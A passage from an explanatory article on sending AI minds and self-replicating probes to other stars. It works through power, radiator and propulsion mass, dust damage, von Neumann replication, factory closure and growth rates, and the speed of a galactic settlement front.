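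Radiators weigh as much as solar cells because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water carries that heat away, but a craft in space must radiate it or eject hot material. A flat panel at 77°C radiates at most about 1.7 kilowatts per square metre, counting both faces, so radiating 100 megawatts takes at least 59,000 square metres of panel, or about eight football pitches. Hotter panels could be much smaller, because radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, but the chips would have to survive the heat.

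At three-tenths of Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, 9 tons of solar cells could in principle produce as much power as 100 tons would at Earth's distance. But the radiators would be no smaller, and the craft would need a shield against the star's heat. Hein and Baxter therefore expect a compromise, with the craft orbiting as close to the star as its parts can withstand.

There is almost no light to collect between the stars. One light-year from the Sun, a square metre receives about a third of a millionth of a watt of sunlight. Collecting 100 megawatts there would take perfect solar cells with twice the area of all the land on Earth. Hein and Baxter's design therefore keeps the mind switched off until it reaches the target star.

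A nuclear reactor could keep the mind awake. At one-third efficiency, running the mind for a century would mean splitting about 12 tons of uranium, which is little compared with 260 tons. But the reactor would add 200 megawatts of waste heat to the computer's 100, and it would need its own radiators. The mind therefore sleeps to save mass. A small caretaker computer could look after the craft on a kilowatt from a nuclear battery, but it could not usefully wake the main mind in an emergency, because on a kilowatt that mind would run 100,000 times slower than normal and take 274 years to do a day's thinking.

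### Whether the estimate is too heavy

An estimate of 10²⁰ operations per second is high. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating the requirement and consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, his employer, he judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. At the same ratios as before, that takes 0.4 kilograms of computers, a kilogram each of solar cells and radiators, and 0.2 kilograms of other systems, for a total of 2.6 kilograms, a hundred-thousandth of the original budget.

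This lighter mind could also run for the whole journey, because it would need only a kilowatt. But Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain. His method based on signalling between neurons gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which corresponds to a mass of 26 grams to 260 kilograms. Some parts, such as an antenna that can reach home, would not shrink in proportion. Besides enough processing power, a mind needs the right software and the memory to hold it.

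NVIDIA's DGX B300, a present-day server with eight AI chips, performs 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and weighs 123 to 168 kilograms, depending on its power supply. That is about 4 to 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per kilogram, already within a factor of six of what Hein and Baxter assumed for 2050. Its energy efficiency is about five times better than they assumed. For a 100-megawatt site filled with its newer Vera Rubin chips, NVIDIA lists 7 × 10²⁰ operations per second, enough for seven brains under Hein and Baxter's assumptions.

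These figures are for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, while supercomputer ratings like MareNostrum's normally use 64-bit numbers. A Rubin chip is about 500 times slower at 64 bits. AI models work well at low precision, so the 8-bit figures are fairer for them, but a detailed brain simulation might need higher precision.

The server would also need protection from radiation. Hein and Baxter found that spacecraft computers had only about a hundredth of the processing power per kilogram of computers on the ground. Based on the B300's figures, 10¹⁵ operations per second takes about 2 kilograms of hardware on the ground, so it would take about 200 kilograms on a spacecraft. Even so, 260 tons looks like far more than the mind alone would need. The robots, furnaces and tools that a Founder needs could easily outweigh the server.

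### The energy of a fast craft

Mass matters because of kinetic energy, the energy of motion. At moderate speeds it is

E = ½mv²

where m is the mass and v the speed. At a tenth of light speed, 10 kilograms has about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules, the output of a one-gigawatt power station over 52 days. The 260-ton payload has about 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly as much as all the world's power stations generate in a year.

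Closer to the speed of light, this formula gives too low an answer. The exact one is

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed the exact result is less than 1 per cent higher, so the simple formula will do. At half of light speed it is 24 per cent higher, and at 99 per cent it is more than 12 times higher. A planner should switch to the exact formula somewhere above a fifth of light speed, where the error passes 3 per cent.

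### Stopping at the other end

A craft meant to stay at its destination has to lose all of this energy, and how it was launched determines what it still has available for braking.

| Way of leaving | What the craft carries for departure | What it has for slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion rocket | Engine and fuel | The same engine, with fuel it has carried all the way |
| Sail pushed by a laser at home | A very thin sail | Nothing, unless it also carries a brake |
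| Magnetic launcher at home | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless it also carries a brake |

A rocket suffers most because it has to accelerate its own braking fuel. The change in speed it can achieve is

Δv = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁))

where m₀ is the mass before the burn, m₁ the mass after it, and u the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, put u at 0.084 for fusion, 0.040 for fission and 0.567 for antimatter. With their fusion figure, stopping from a tenth of light speed takes a craft 3.3 times as heavy as its payload. A craft that also uses the rocket to leave has to pay this factor twice, so it must start almost 11 times as heavy. For the 260-ton payload, that means about 850 tons if something else does the launching and 2,800 if nothing does. A real fusion rocket would do worse, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume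 near-perfect fusion and a craft that feeds its own engine and tanks into the exhaust as it goes.

Daedalus's designers avoided the problem of stopping by planning to fly straight past the target star. That works for a survey, but a craft sent to found an outpost has to stop.

A laser-driven sail carries no fuel. Lingam and Loeb (2020), in *Propulsion of Spacecrafts to Relativistic Speeds Using Natural Astrophysical Sources*, describe the best-known plan, Breakthrough Starshot, which would use a laser of about 100 gigawatts to send a craft weighing grams to the nearest star at a fifth of light speed. Light pushes so gently that a 100-gigawatt beam reflecting off a perfect mirror exerts a force equal to about the weight of a 68-kilogram person. If we ignore the sail's mass, that force would bring a 2.6-kilogram payload to a tenth of light speed in about 32 hours, by which time the craft would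 be 12 times as far from the laser as Earth is from the Sun. The 260-ton payload would take 370 years and travel more than 18 light-years, overshooting a star 10 light-years away, so a payload that heavy would need a far more powerful laser.

Lingam and Loeb also consider replacing the laser with natural light. A typical supernova could drive a very thin sail to about 15 per cent of light speed, but the craft would have to wait beside a star that was about to explode, and the trip there might take 100,000 years.

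Magnetic launchers, such as coilguns, pull the craft along a line of electromagnets. The craft can be small and simple, but it must survive the acceleration. Reaching a tenth of light speed with an acceleration of 100 times Earth's gravity requires a launcher three times as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Craft launched by laser or launcher could brake against the thin gas between the stars. A magnetic sail is a large loop of superconducting wire whose field slows the craft by deflecting charged particles. Hein suggests combining it with an electric sail, which repels the particles with long charged wires. The drag weakens as the craft slows, so a rocket would have to do the final braking. If drag had slowed the craft to half a per cent of light speed, an ideal fusion rocket would add only about 6 per cent to its mass. This makes a launch from home followed by magnetic braking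 the most attractive combination in theory, though no one has flown a magnetic sail.

The first craft could also make stopping easier for later ones. In Baxter's story *StarCall*, a beam of matter from Earth orbit launches a probe to Alpha Centauri, where the probe brakes with its own fusion engine and builds a second beam station from local material. Later craft can use that beam to stop, so they need no braking fuel and can carry far more cargo.

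### Dust, radiation and age

At a tenth of light speed, a dust grain weighing a millionth of a gram hits with the energy of about 100 grams of TNT. Most interstellar grains are far smaller and wear the craft away gradually. In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang and colleagues (2016) calculated the damage to a craft travelling to Alpha Centauri at a fifth of light speed. Dust would erode about half a millimetre from the front of the craft. Gas would damage quartz to a depth of about a tenth of a millimetre, and graphite much less.

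A graphite shield 5 millimetres thick would be ten times as thick as the layer dust is expected to erode, and would weigh 11 kilograms per square metre. A long, narrow craft could carry such a shield, but shielding eight football pitches of radiator would take about 650 tons, so the craft should keep its radiators and solar cells folded behind the shield until it arrives. A sail is too large to shield. *Relativistic Gas Drag on Dust Grains and Implications* (2017) estimates that dust would make holes in up to 1 per cent of the sail's area by the time it reached Alpha Centauri, while gas would pass through causing little damage. Lingam and Loeb suggest folding the sail away after use.

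Conditions could be much worse on other routes, because dense clouds in the galaxy's arms can hold a thousand times more dust, according to *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020). The paper also notes that no theory describes how a grain behaves when it hits a solid at close to light speed, and that protection might require a thick, heavy bulge at the front of the craft. Slower craft have a large advantage because they need less shielding and less energy.

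Cosmic rays come from every direction, and a shield thick enough to stop the most energetic ones would be very heavy. A single particle can flip a bit in memory or ruin a transistor. Hein and Baxter suggest radiation-hardened electronics and self-repairing circuits, and think switching the mind off may prevent some kinds of damage.

Flipped bits are easier to deal with than broken parts. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and the craft holds 10 trillion bits, a little over a terabyte. A single copy would pick up about 10 million errors between checks. If the craft keeps three copies and takes a majority vote on every bit, an error survives only when at least two copies flip in the same place, which leaves about 30 errors. Checking ten times as often cuts the chance of a double flip between checks to a hundredth, so even with ten times as many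 checks, the total number of surviving errors falls to a tenth. Better error-correcting codes give this kind of protection with far less extra memory, but the caretaker still has to stay awake to run the checks.

Spare copies could weigh very little. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an experiment that stored data in DNA at 6 × 10²⁰ bits per gram. At that density, one gram could hold nearly 19,000 copies of a 4-petabyte upload. The caretaker would need a chemical laboratory to read them, so DNA would suit a last-resort archive better than working memory.

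Hardware also wears out. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, began sending unreadable data in November 2023. Engineers took five months to trace the fault to one memory chip, move the affected code elsewhere and get readable data back. The craft was less than a light-day away. An interstellar craft would have to find and fix such a fault by itself, and might face hundreds of them.

Hein and Baxter propose building the computer from modules that robots can replace from a store of spares. A workshop that makes parts from raw stock would cover more kinds of failure, because nobody would have to guess before launch which parts will break. But the workshop and the robots can break too. Hein and Baxter discuss Vernor Vinge's story *Long Shot* (1972), in which an AI's memory decays during a 10,000-year voyage until it forgets why it was sent, and only a backup saves the mission. A sensible craft would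 carry at least two complete caretakers, each able to repair the other.

### Eternity in six hours

Armstrong and Sandberg apply the same physics to the largest launch anyone has studied in detail. They conclude that one solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output. They wanted to show that the Fermi question applies to other galaxies as well as our own. They use exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows and assuming that future engineers can achieve it. In particular, they assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

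Each probe delivers a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and much else. Armstrong and Sandberg put its mass at 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They describe an acorn, which weighs about a gram at its lightest, as a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. Their upper limit of 500 tons comes from Robert Freitas's 1980 design.

The energy comes from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. Launching material into space uses a tenth of their power, and processing and losses take up the rest. Factories take five years to turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit. The new collectors then beam power back to the mines. Each batch powers the mining for a much larger one, so dismantling the planet takes 31 years, and most of the mass is removed in the last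 four. Half of Mercury's mass would make a shell of mirrors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

This speed depends on machines that reproduce industry without human help, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If every step took ten times as long, the job would take 312 years.

Coilguns or similar launchers then fire the probes. Each probe flies directly to its target galaxy instead of hopping from one galaxy to the next, and those with rockets use them only to stop. Probes without rockets would go to very distant galaxies, because the expansion of the universe would remove most of their speed relative to the target before they arrived.

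| | Fission | Fusion | Antimatter | No rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch speed (% of light speed) | 50 | 80 | 99 | 99 |
| Mass of each probe | 35 tons | 15 tons | 5 kg | 1 kg |
| Greatest distance (billion light-years) | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Probes per galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Time to collect the energy | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours | 24 minutes |
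| The same with a 500-ton replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years | 754 years |

The six hours in the title is the time a finished swarm would take to collect the energy for the fusion launch, not the time needed to launch the probes. The figure assumes that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers waste half of that. Launching all 1.5 billion probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second, compared with one every 21 seconds if the launches were spread over a thousand years. The probes would then travel for up to billions of years.

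The launchers would be enormous too. A launcher as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a fusion probe at about 41,000 times Earth's gravity. Reducing this to about 400 times would take one three times as long as the distance from the Sun to Neptune.

### Where the intergalactic plan is weakest

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. They assume that a fission rocket gets 90 per cent of the theoretical energy from its fuel. If it got only 50 per cent, then by the rocket equation the mass needed to stop a 30-gram replicator from half of light speed would rise from 31 tons to about 3,500 tons.

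"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that a probe can survive a dust impact equal to a grenade blast but nothing larger. At 99 per cent of light speed, a probe heading for the most distant galaxies then has about a 1 in 31 chance of arriving. The paper proposes sending 40 to each galaxy "to guarantee that one arrives", but 40 independent probes have only a 73 per cent chance that at least one gets through. A 99 per cent chance takes about 140 probes, which would raise the time needed to collect energy for the antimatter launch from 2.3 hours to about 8. Sending more copies would not help if all of them had the same design flaw.

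Sending extra probes can compensate for slightly more dust but not for much more, because a probe's chance of survival falls exponentially as dust increases. If there were ten times as many dangerous grains, that chance would drop from 1 in 31 to about 1 in 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that with ten times the dust, it would be difficult to go beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

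The paper understates the problem posed by the shape of its probes. It assumes a cross-section of one square centimetre during the cruise. At the density of water, a 5-kilogram antimatter probe would then be a rod 50 metres long, and a 15-ton fusion probe would be a needle 150 kilometres long. Widening the fusion probe to 100 square centimetres would still leave it 1.5 kilometres long and would multiply the impacts by 100. Under the paper's dust model, it could then expect about 30 fatal hits on the way to the farthest galaxies, instead of 0.3. The fusion probe therefore needs shielding that the paper leaves out.

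The fuel might not last either. Half of any stock of uranium-235 decays every 704 million years, so a fission probe that cruised for 4 billion years would arrive with 2 per cent of its original uranium-235. The fusion calculation uses tritium, half of which decays every 12 years. Tritium decays into helium-3, which can also fuse with deuterium and releases about as much energy, but only at higher temperatures. These problems may have solutions. For example, the probe could carry uranium-238, which decays more slowly, and turn it into plutonium on arrival. But such solutions would complicate the rocket, which would have to work the first time after billions of years in the cold.

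A sturdier probe could avoid several of these weaknesses and still take a manageable amount of energy to launch. Suppose that each probe weighs 50 tons, most of it shielding around a one-ton payload, and that it travels at 90 per cent of light speed and does most of its braking with a magnetic sail. A trillion of them would be enough to send several hundred to every galaxy in reach. With Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, launching them all would take about three years of the Sun's output rather than six hours, which is still little for a civilisation that has a Dyson swarm and can spread the launches over millennia. The sturdier probe would also have to keep its sensors, steering and repair systems working for the whole voyage. A simple, dormant probe has less to go wrong, but it can't steer around danger.

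The replicator's mass matters more than any of this. An acorn can weigh a gram because it sprouts in soil, with air and water around it, and builds only an oak. A replicator on an asteroid would have to find its own materials and eventually build telescopes, computers and launchers. If its mind alone weighed 2.6 kilograms, the six hours for the fusion launch would become three weeks, and with Hein and Baxter's 260-ton payload they would become 5,900 years.

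## Founding an outpost from local materials

However light the craft is, its machines must start making things soon after they arrive, because everything aboard will eventually wear out. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock, even on Earth, so the evidence for this stage consists of design studies, simple growth models, and laboratory demonstrations of single steps.

### From survey to first metal

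Founding an outpost starts with a survey from orbit. Small landers then sample the most promising asteroids and moons. If the samples don't match the survey's maps, the AIs need to know before the seed lands, because it may not be able to take off again.

Small bodies are easier to reach because their gravity is weak, but they may lack some ingredients. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, rule out planets and large moons for their small probe because landing and taking off would use too much energy and propellant. They choose asteroids, but need two kinds: metallic ones for metal powder, and dark, carbon-rich ones for the compounds that bind the powder together. Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, picks a small moon of a giant planet instead, because his starship needs 10 million tons of fusion fuel from the planet's atmosphere. At a bad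 site, the ore will get poorer as the diggers go deeper, so the seed should keep enough propellant to move once.

The seed has to bring its first power supply. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) estimates that a 20-ton factory module needs about 2 megawatts. At Earth's distance from the Sun, that takes roughly a football pitch of solar panels. Freitas's machines reuse a 412-megawatt reactor from the starship's last stage, though they draw only 18 megawatts at first. Mining can begin once the supply exceeds what the heaters and computers use. Without that surplus, the batteries lose a little charge each day.

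*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes how mining might start on the Moon. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight and let it set into flat slabs of basalt, which give the factory a firm floor. Other robots then strip-mine a circular pit around the factory. On an asteroid, a digger would need anchors, because pushing down would also push it off into space. Trouble such as worn cutters or dust in the bearings shows up as falling output per machine.

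Refining turns ore into pure metals, glass and gases, but it also uses up chemicals. Freitas cites a design for an aluminium plant in which acids, salts and other process chemicals make up 13 per cent of the mass. If 1 per cent of the chlorine escapes with each batch, half of it is gone after 69 batches, and it is hard to replace because ordinary asteroid rock contains only about one part in 10,000 of chlorine. The refinery therefore has to recover nearly all its chemicals before the outpost can depend on it. A leak will be detectable in the chemical stocks long before it affects the metal.

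### From parts to a receiver

The workshops can start making parts once the metal comes out the same every time. Precision matters more than speed at this stage. If a machine has 10,000 parts and each has a 99.99 per cent chance of being good, the chance that all of them are good is only 37 per cent, so robots should test the parts before assembling them. Freitas includes a separate kind of robot, the Verifier, to sample the output of all the others. Its gauges also need checking against standards brought from home, because a worn gauge can pass faulty parts.

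The NASA design puts stores of material and parts between the stages, so that a breakdown in one stage doesn't immediately stop the next. But a full store can hide a failing workshop for months, so the computers have to monitor how fast each store fills as well as whether the next stage is running.

A new digger or furnace has been assembled correctly if it does the same job as the old one. A factory needs a stricter test, because its products must also be able to make things. In the NASA team's Fertility Test, a robot builds a copy of itself, and the copy must then build another. Small errors might still accumulate over many generations, which is a problem for the rules that govern distant outposts.

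As the outpost adds machines, it can run them from its imported computers for a while, but each new machine leaves less processing power for the rest. Robots will start to wait for instructions, or plans that used to take a night to compute will take a week. Locally made chips can be worse than the imported ones, as long as they are reliable enough to take over simple jobs and leave the good processors free for thinking.

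The outpost builds its receiver last because new minds need processors and memory to run on, and because a large receiver works much better than a small one. Suppose home and the outpost are 10 light-years apart and each has a mirror 10 metres wide. Even if one photon of infrared light could carry each bit, sending a billion bits a second would take a laser of about 180 megawatts at home. If the outpost builds a mirror 100 metres wide, the laser needs less than 2 megawatts. A failed receiver is hard to recognise, since silence could also mean that home has stopped transmitting, but the outpost can test the equipment by placing a faint beacon on the far side of its own system.

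### Von Neumann's logic of copying

Everything so far assumes that a machine can make another as complicated as itself. People used to argue that it can't, because a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. The description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on for ever.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description in two ways. Call the machine that builds things A, the machine that copies instructions B, the controller that runs them both C, and the instructions D. D describes A, B and C. The parent works in three steps:

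1. C has A read D and build a new A, B and C.
2. C has B copy D, without interpreting it.
3. C puts the copy of D into the new machine and switches it on.

In symbols, A + B + C + D makes another A + B + C + D. The instructions needn't describe themselves, because B can copy them without interpreting them, as a photocopier copies a page.

The instructions, D, have to describe both the builder and the copier, B. If D leaves out B, the parent still makes a child and gives it a copy of D, and the child can still build. But the child has no copier, so its own offspring get no instructions and can make nothing. A quick inspection of the child might miss this fault, but the Fertility Test would catch it.

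Living cells work in much the same way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its offspring. Von Neumann worked out this logic several years before biologists knew the structure of DNA.

John von Neumann first imagined a self-copying machine floating among spare parts, picking them up and joining them. He then made the idea rigorous with an endless grid of squares. Each square can be in any of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. Freitas describes the pattern that copies itself as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the instructions.

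### Why the proof doesn't supply a factory

On von Neumann's grid, the machine can turn a blank square into any component it needs without using energy or ore, and nothing wears out. It needs blank squares to build on, and has no general way to find out what is in a square that isn't blank. The version with spare parts is closer to a real machine, but its parts are ready-made. The proof shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, but it leaves out nearly all the practical problems of mining.

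Copying can also be trivially easy. The NASA team imagined a robot that only has to put a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. This counts as making a duplicate, but the factory that supplied the second robot did all the work. The achievement therefore depends on how simple the starting materials are, and the team's plan for developing a self-copying factory has four phases that make them steadily simpler:

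| Phase | What people supply | What the machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | Build a copy that can build another |
| B | More kinds of finished parts | Build useful products as well |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Make all the parts, including those of the workshop |
| D | Soil and ore | Refine the materials too |

Laboratory machines are mostly at phase A. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, made shaped blocks that stayed separate when he shook them in a tray. If he first put in a linked pair, the other blocks linked up in the same pattern. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a four-cube robot that could assemble a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes. People supplied the cubes, each with its own motor and processor. Borgue and Hein found that later self-copying robots also relied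 on prefabricated parts.

RepRap, a desktop 3D printer, came closer to phase C. By 2008 it could print about half of its own parts from plastic, but people had to buy the motors and electronics and assemble the machine. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University showed robots that grew by attaching more of the motorised bars they were made of. One added a bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. This is useful for repair, since a damaged robot could take parts from one that no longer works, but people made every bar in a workshop.

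Work with local materials has progressed furthest on simple products. An instrument on the Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023. In 2025, Felix Lang and colleagues at the University of Potsdam reported making solar cells on glass melted from imitation lunar soil. The thin layer that generates the electricity would still come from Earth, but they estimated that using local glass would cut the launch mass by about 99 per cent.

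Commercial plans divide the work in a similar way. Ivliev describes Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026, with about 80 per cent of its output meant for orbit. The plant would make its chips on Earth, in Texas, while the lunar factories on SpaceX's roadmap would make solar panels and radiators.

### Closure and the last few per cent

Closure is the share of its own parts that an outpost can make without imports, measured by mass or by number of parts. In an invented example, a workshop that makes every beam, pipe and casing of a robot might reach 95 per cent closure by mass but only 60 per cent by number of parts. Closure by mass matters for launch costs, but survival depends on how many kinds of essential part the outpost can't make, because lacking even one is enough to stop production.

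The NASA team distinguished closure of parts from closure of materials. An outpost must be able to make all its components and find every element and chemical that goes into them. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), count 84 chemical elements in Freitas's probe.

A single rare element can account for most of the mining. The engines of Freitas's starship use a lot of molybdenum, so each new ship needs about 64,000 tons of it. Typical asteroid rock contains 1.6 parts per million. To get enough in 500 years, the factory must dig up 2.5 tons of rock every second for the molybdenum alone. That is about two-thirds of all the ore Freitas expects it to process. Designing an engine without molybdenum would therefore save more effort than doubling the speed of the diggers.

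Closing one gap in what a factory can make often opens others. To make ball bearings, for example, it needs a grinder, and the grinder needs hard abrasives and a very accurate spindle that itself runs on bearings. The early gaps are easy to close because a few general tools, such as furnaces, lathes and printers, can make most of the factory's mass. The last few per cent tend to need specialised machines that each make only one kind of thing and have parts of their own.

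Processors are the extreme case, because a modern chip needs extremely pure silicon, dozens of layers of other materials, and machines that can print features thousands of times thinner than a hair. Freitas assumes that robots making chips produce about 1,600 times less per kilogram of robot than robots making ordinary parts. On that assumption, his 443-ton seed would have needed 709 tons of robots to make chips and another 709 tons to assemble them into computers.

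He solved this by delaying most of the work. Half of the robots set aside for electronics would start by making only copies of themselves. After 267 years, they and their copies would rearrange their modules and become chip-makers. This cuts the starting mass to about 82 tons for each of the two kinds.

The idea of growing first and specialising later is sound, but Freitas's numbers are too optimistic. He assumed that a one-ton robot could produce as much as a worker in a chip factory of the time, which leaves out the mass of the factory itself. He also assumed that a chip-making robot would use much the same modules as an ordinary one, but it's hard to see how a lathe could rearrange itself into a machine that prints circuits with light.

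### Making simpler parts

Another approach is to redesign the machines so that they need fewer parts that are hard to make. Ellery favours designs that use common materials, and his group has focused on electric motors and control circuits because nearly every machine in a factory needs both. The group has 3D-printed motor cores from plastic filled with iron powder. For electronics, Ellery proposes vacuum tubes, which early computers used. They need metal, glass or ceramic, and a vacuum, all of which the Moon can supply, and they don't need ultrapure silicon. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) also reports a way to 3D-print neural network circuits from a similar range of materials.

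Vacuum-tube circuits made at the outpost could work well for a digger that has to follow a track and stop when it hits something, but they won't be enough to run new minds. One of the leading AI chips of 2025 has about 200 billion transistors, and the same number of vacuum tubes would weigh 200,000 tons even at a gram each. An outpost that can make motors and vacuum tubes could therefore build many simple machines, but it would still need imported processors to run its minds until it had a chip plant.

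Ellery also argues that machines could build a nuclear reactor from lunar materials. He suggests a design like Britain's early Magnox power stations, which ran on unenriched uranium. Such a reactor would help an outpost far from its star, where solar panels produce little power.

### Full or partial replication

Borgue and Hein's design includes imported parts from the start. Their probe would weigh about 70 kilograms and copy itself in the asteroid belt, using a small printer that works with metal clay, a paste of metal powder and binder. It would bring chips, sensors, radios and rolls of solar cells from Earth, with spare sets for its copies. They estimate that the probe could replicate 70 per cent of its mass and could fly within ten years of their paper.

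The replicating probe mostly copies its own mining and printing equipment, which makes up about 45 of the 47 kilograms it can copy. A conventional probe, which doesn't need that equipment, would weigh only 25 kilograms, and nearly all of it would be parts that the replicating probe can't make.

Borgue and Hein calculate that replication becomes cheaper to launch than conventional probes after about 17 copies. If 70 per cent of each copy's mass is produced locally, the copy needs 21 kilograms of parts from Earth, 4 kilograms less than a conventional probe. It therefore takes 17 or 18 copies to make up for the 70 kilograms of the first replicator. But their table of masses lists 23 kilograms of imported parts, so the true share is 67 per cent. That halves the saving to 2 kilograms per copy and moves the break-even point to 35 copies. Producing a larger share locally lowers the break-even point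 sharply, and at 90 per cent they find that four copies are enough.

An outpost needs more miners and printers in its early years, so partial replication suits it better than it suits a fleet of survey probes, but problems arise later. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, modelled a lunar industry that starts with about 8 tons of machines. These build a cruder second generation that is two and a half times as heavy, because the local alloys are poor. Later generations improve. The share of electronics made on the Moon rises from 90 per cent in the third generation to 100 per cent in the sixth.

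In Metzger and colleagues' model, building up industry on the Moon takes 12 to 41 tons of cargo from Earth, depending on how fast the industry grows. If the Moon never makes its own computer chips, the cargo grows exponentially with the industry, and within a few decades launching enough chips becomes too expensive, even though each one is tiny. Metzger and colleagues conclude that importing some parts from Earth should be a stage on the way to making everything locally.

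Their plan relies on help that an outpost at another star wouldn't have. People on Earth would operate the first lunar robots by remote control, with a delay of about two and a half seconds, and would send parts that nobody had thought to pack. Freitas and Merkle likewise describe a version of NASA's factory in which the computer on the Moon merely passes on commands from Earth. A Founder would need all the skills itself from the first day and would have to bring all its spare chips.

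### How fast a factory could grow

Estimates of how quickly an outpost could grow differ enormously. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) gives one of the fastest, describing a 37-ton installation on the Moon that would make another launcher, processing plant and machine shop in 90 days. Freitas's estimate is among the slowest. His 443-ton seed takes 500 years to grow into a 346,000-ton factory, doubling every 52 years. The factory then needs another 500 years to build one starship. Freitas still prefers this to having the seed build the ship directly, which he calculates would take 390,000 years.

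Printing speed is one limit on how fast a factory can grow. Metzger and colleagues consider a 300-kilogram printer that lays down 0.1 kilograms an hour and has power 70 per cent of the time. They say it takes three months to print its own mass, but their figures give about six. The printers also have to make everything else in the factory, so the factory's doubling time would be longer. They suggest printing moulds and then casting the parts, which is much faster when a factory needs thousands of the same part.

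NASA's growing factory starts with a seed of 100 tons. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team chose this mass partly because NASA could plausibly launch it, so it isn't an estimate of the smallest seed that would work. If such a seed grew to a billion tons (10¹² kilograms), for example, its mass would increase 10-million-fold, which would take a little over 23 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Time to reach 10¹² kg |
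|---|---|---|
| 90 days | SSI's copying time | 6 years |
| 1 year | Illustrative | 23 years |
| 10 years | Illustrative | 233 years |
| 52 years | Freitas's seed | 1,200 years |

Power is a bigger problem than material for a billion-ton outpost. A rocky asteroid about 900 metres across weighs that much. But at Ellery's figure of 2 megawatts for 20 tons, the outpost would use 100 terawatts, about five times as much as human civilisation does today. At Earth's distance from the Sun, it would need solar panels with roughly the area of Germany.

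Slow growth is also fragile, because machines wear out. A factory that doubles every ten years adds about 7 per cent to its mass each year. If its machines last 14 years on average and that 7 per cent is all it can make, its whole output goes into replacements and it doesn't grow. The same wear would barely slow a factory that can double in a year.

Freitas's plan may allow too little for replacing worn-out equipment. His seed grows by 1.3 per cent a year, and he allows less than 0.1 per cent a year for repairs and spares, a figure he took from Daedalus. That implies the equipment lasts more than a thousand years, yet he expects the floating factories that collect his fusion fuel to last only 19. If his diggers and refineries lasted 30 years, the seed would have to produce about three and a half times as much to keep growing at the planned rate.

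A single part that the outpost can't make limits its growth more than a slow doubling time does. Suppose that every machine needs chips weighing a thousandth of its own mass, and the seed brings a ton of them. The outpost can build 1,000 tons of machines and then has to stop. With yearly doubling, it reaches that limit in a little over three years. Growing to a billion tons would take a million tons of chips.

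Resupply from home would hardly help. At a tenth of light speed, the chips would reach an outpost 10 light-years away 110 years after it ordered them. Even if home then sent a ton of chips every year, the outpost could add only 1,000 tons of machines a year. Growth would be linear, and reaching the billion tons would take a million years.

The outpost can make its supply of chips last longer by putting them in fewer machines. If only one machine in a hundred carries an imported processor and the rest have simple local controllers, the same ton of chips is enough for 100,000 tons of machines, or ten doublings. During that time, the AIs have to learn how to make processors from local material. They have ten years if the outpost doubles every year, or a century if it doubles every ten years, provided the imported chips keep working that long.

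## Spreading from star to star, and why no outposts are seen

An outpost that can make its own processors can also build a craft and send it to the next star. If outposts keep doing this, the edge of settled space, called the settlement front, moves outward. Nobody has observed a settlement front, so estimates of its speed come from calculation and simulation. The only observation relevant to these estimates is that no one has seen an alien outpost.

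### How fast the front moves

Each step outward consists of a flight and a period of building, so

front speed = hop length ÷ (flight time + building time)

If ships travel 10 light-years between stars at a tenth of light speed, and each outpost builds for 500 years before sending out the next ships, settlement advances 10 light-years every 600 years. At that rate, it crosses the 100,000 light-years of the galaxy's disc in 6 million years.

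| Hop (light-years) | Craft speed (% of light speed) | Building time (years) | Time to cross the galaxy (million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 6 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 500 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 5,000 | 51 |

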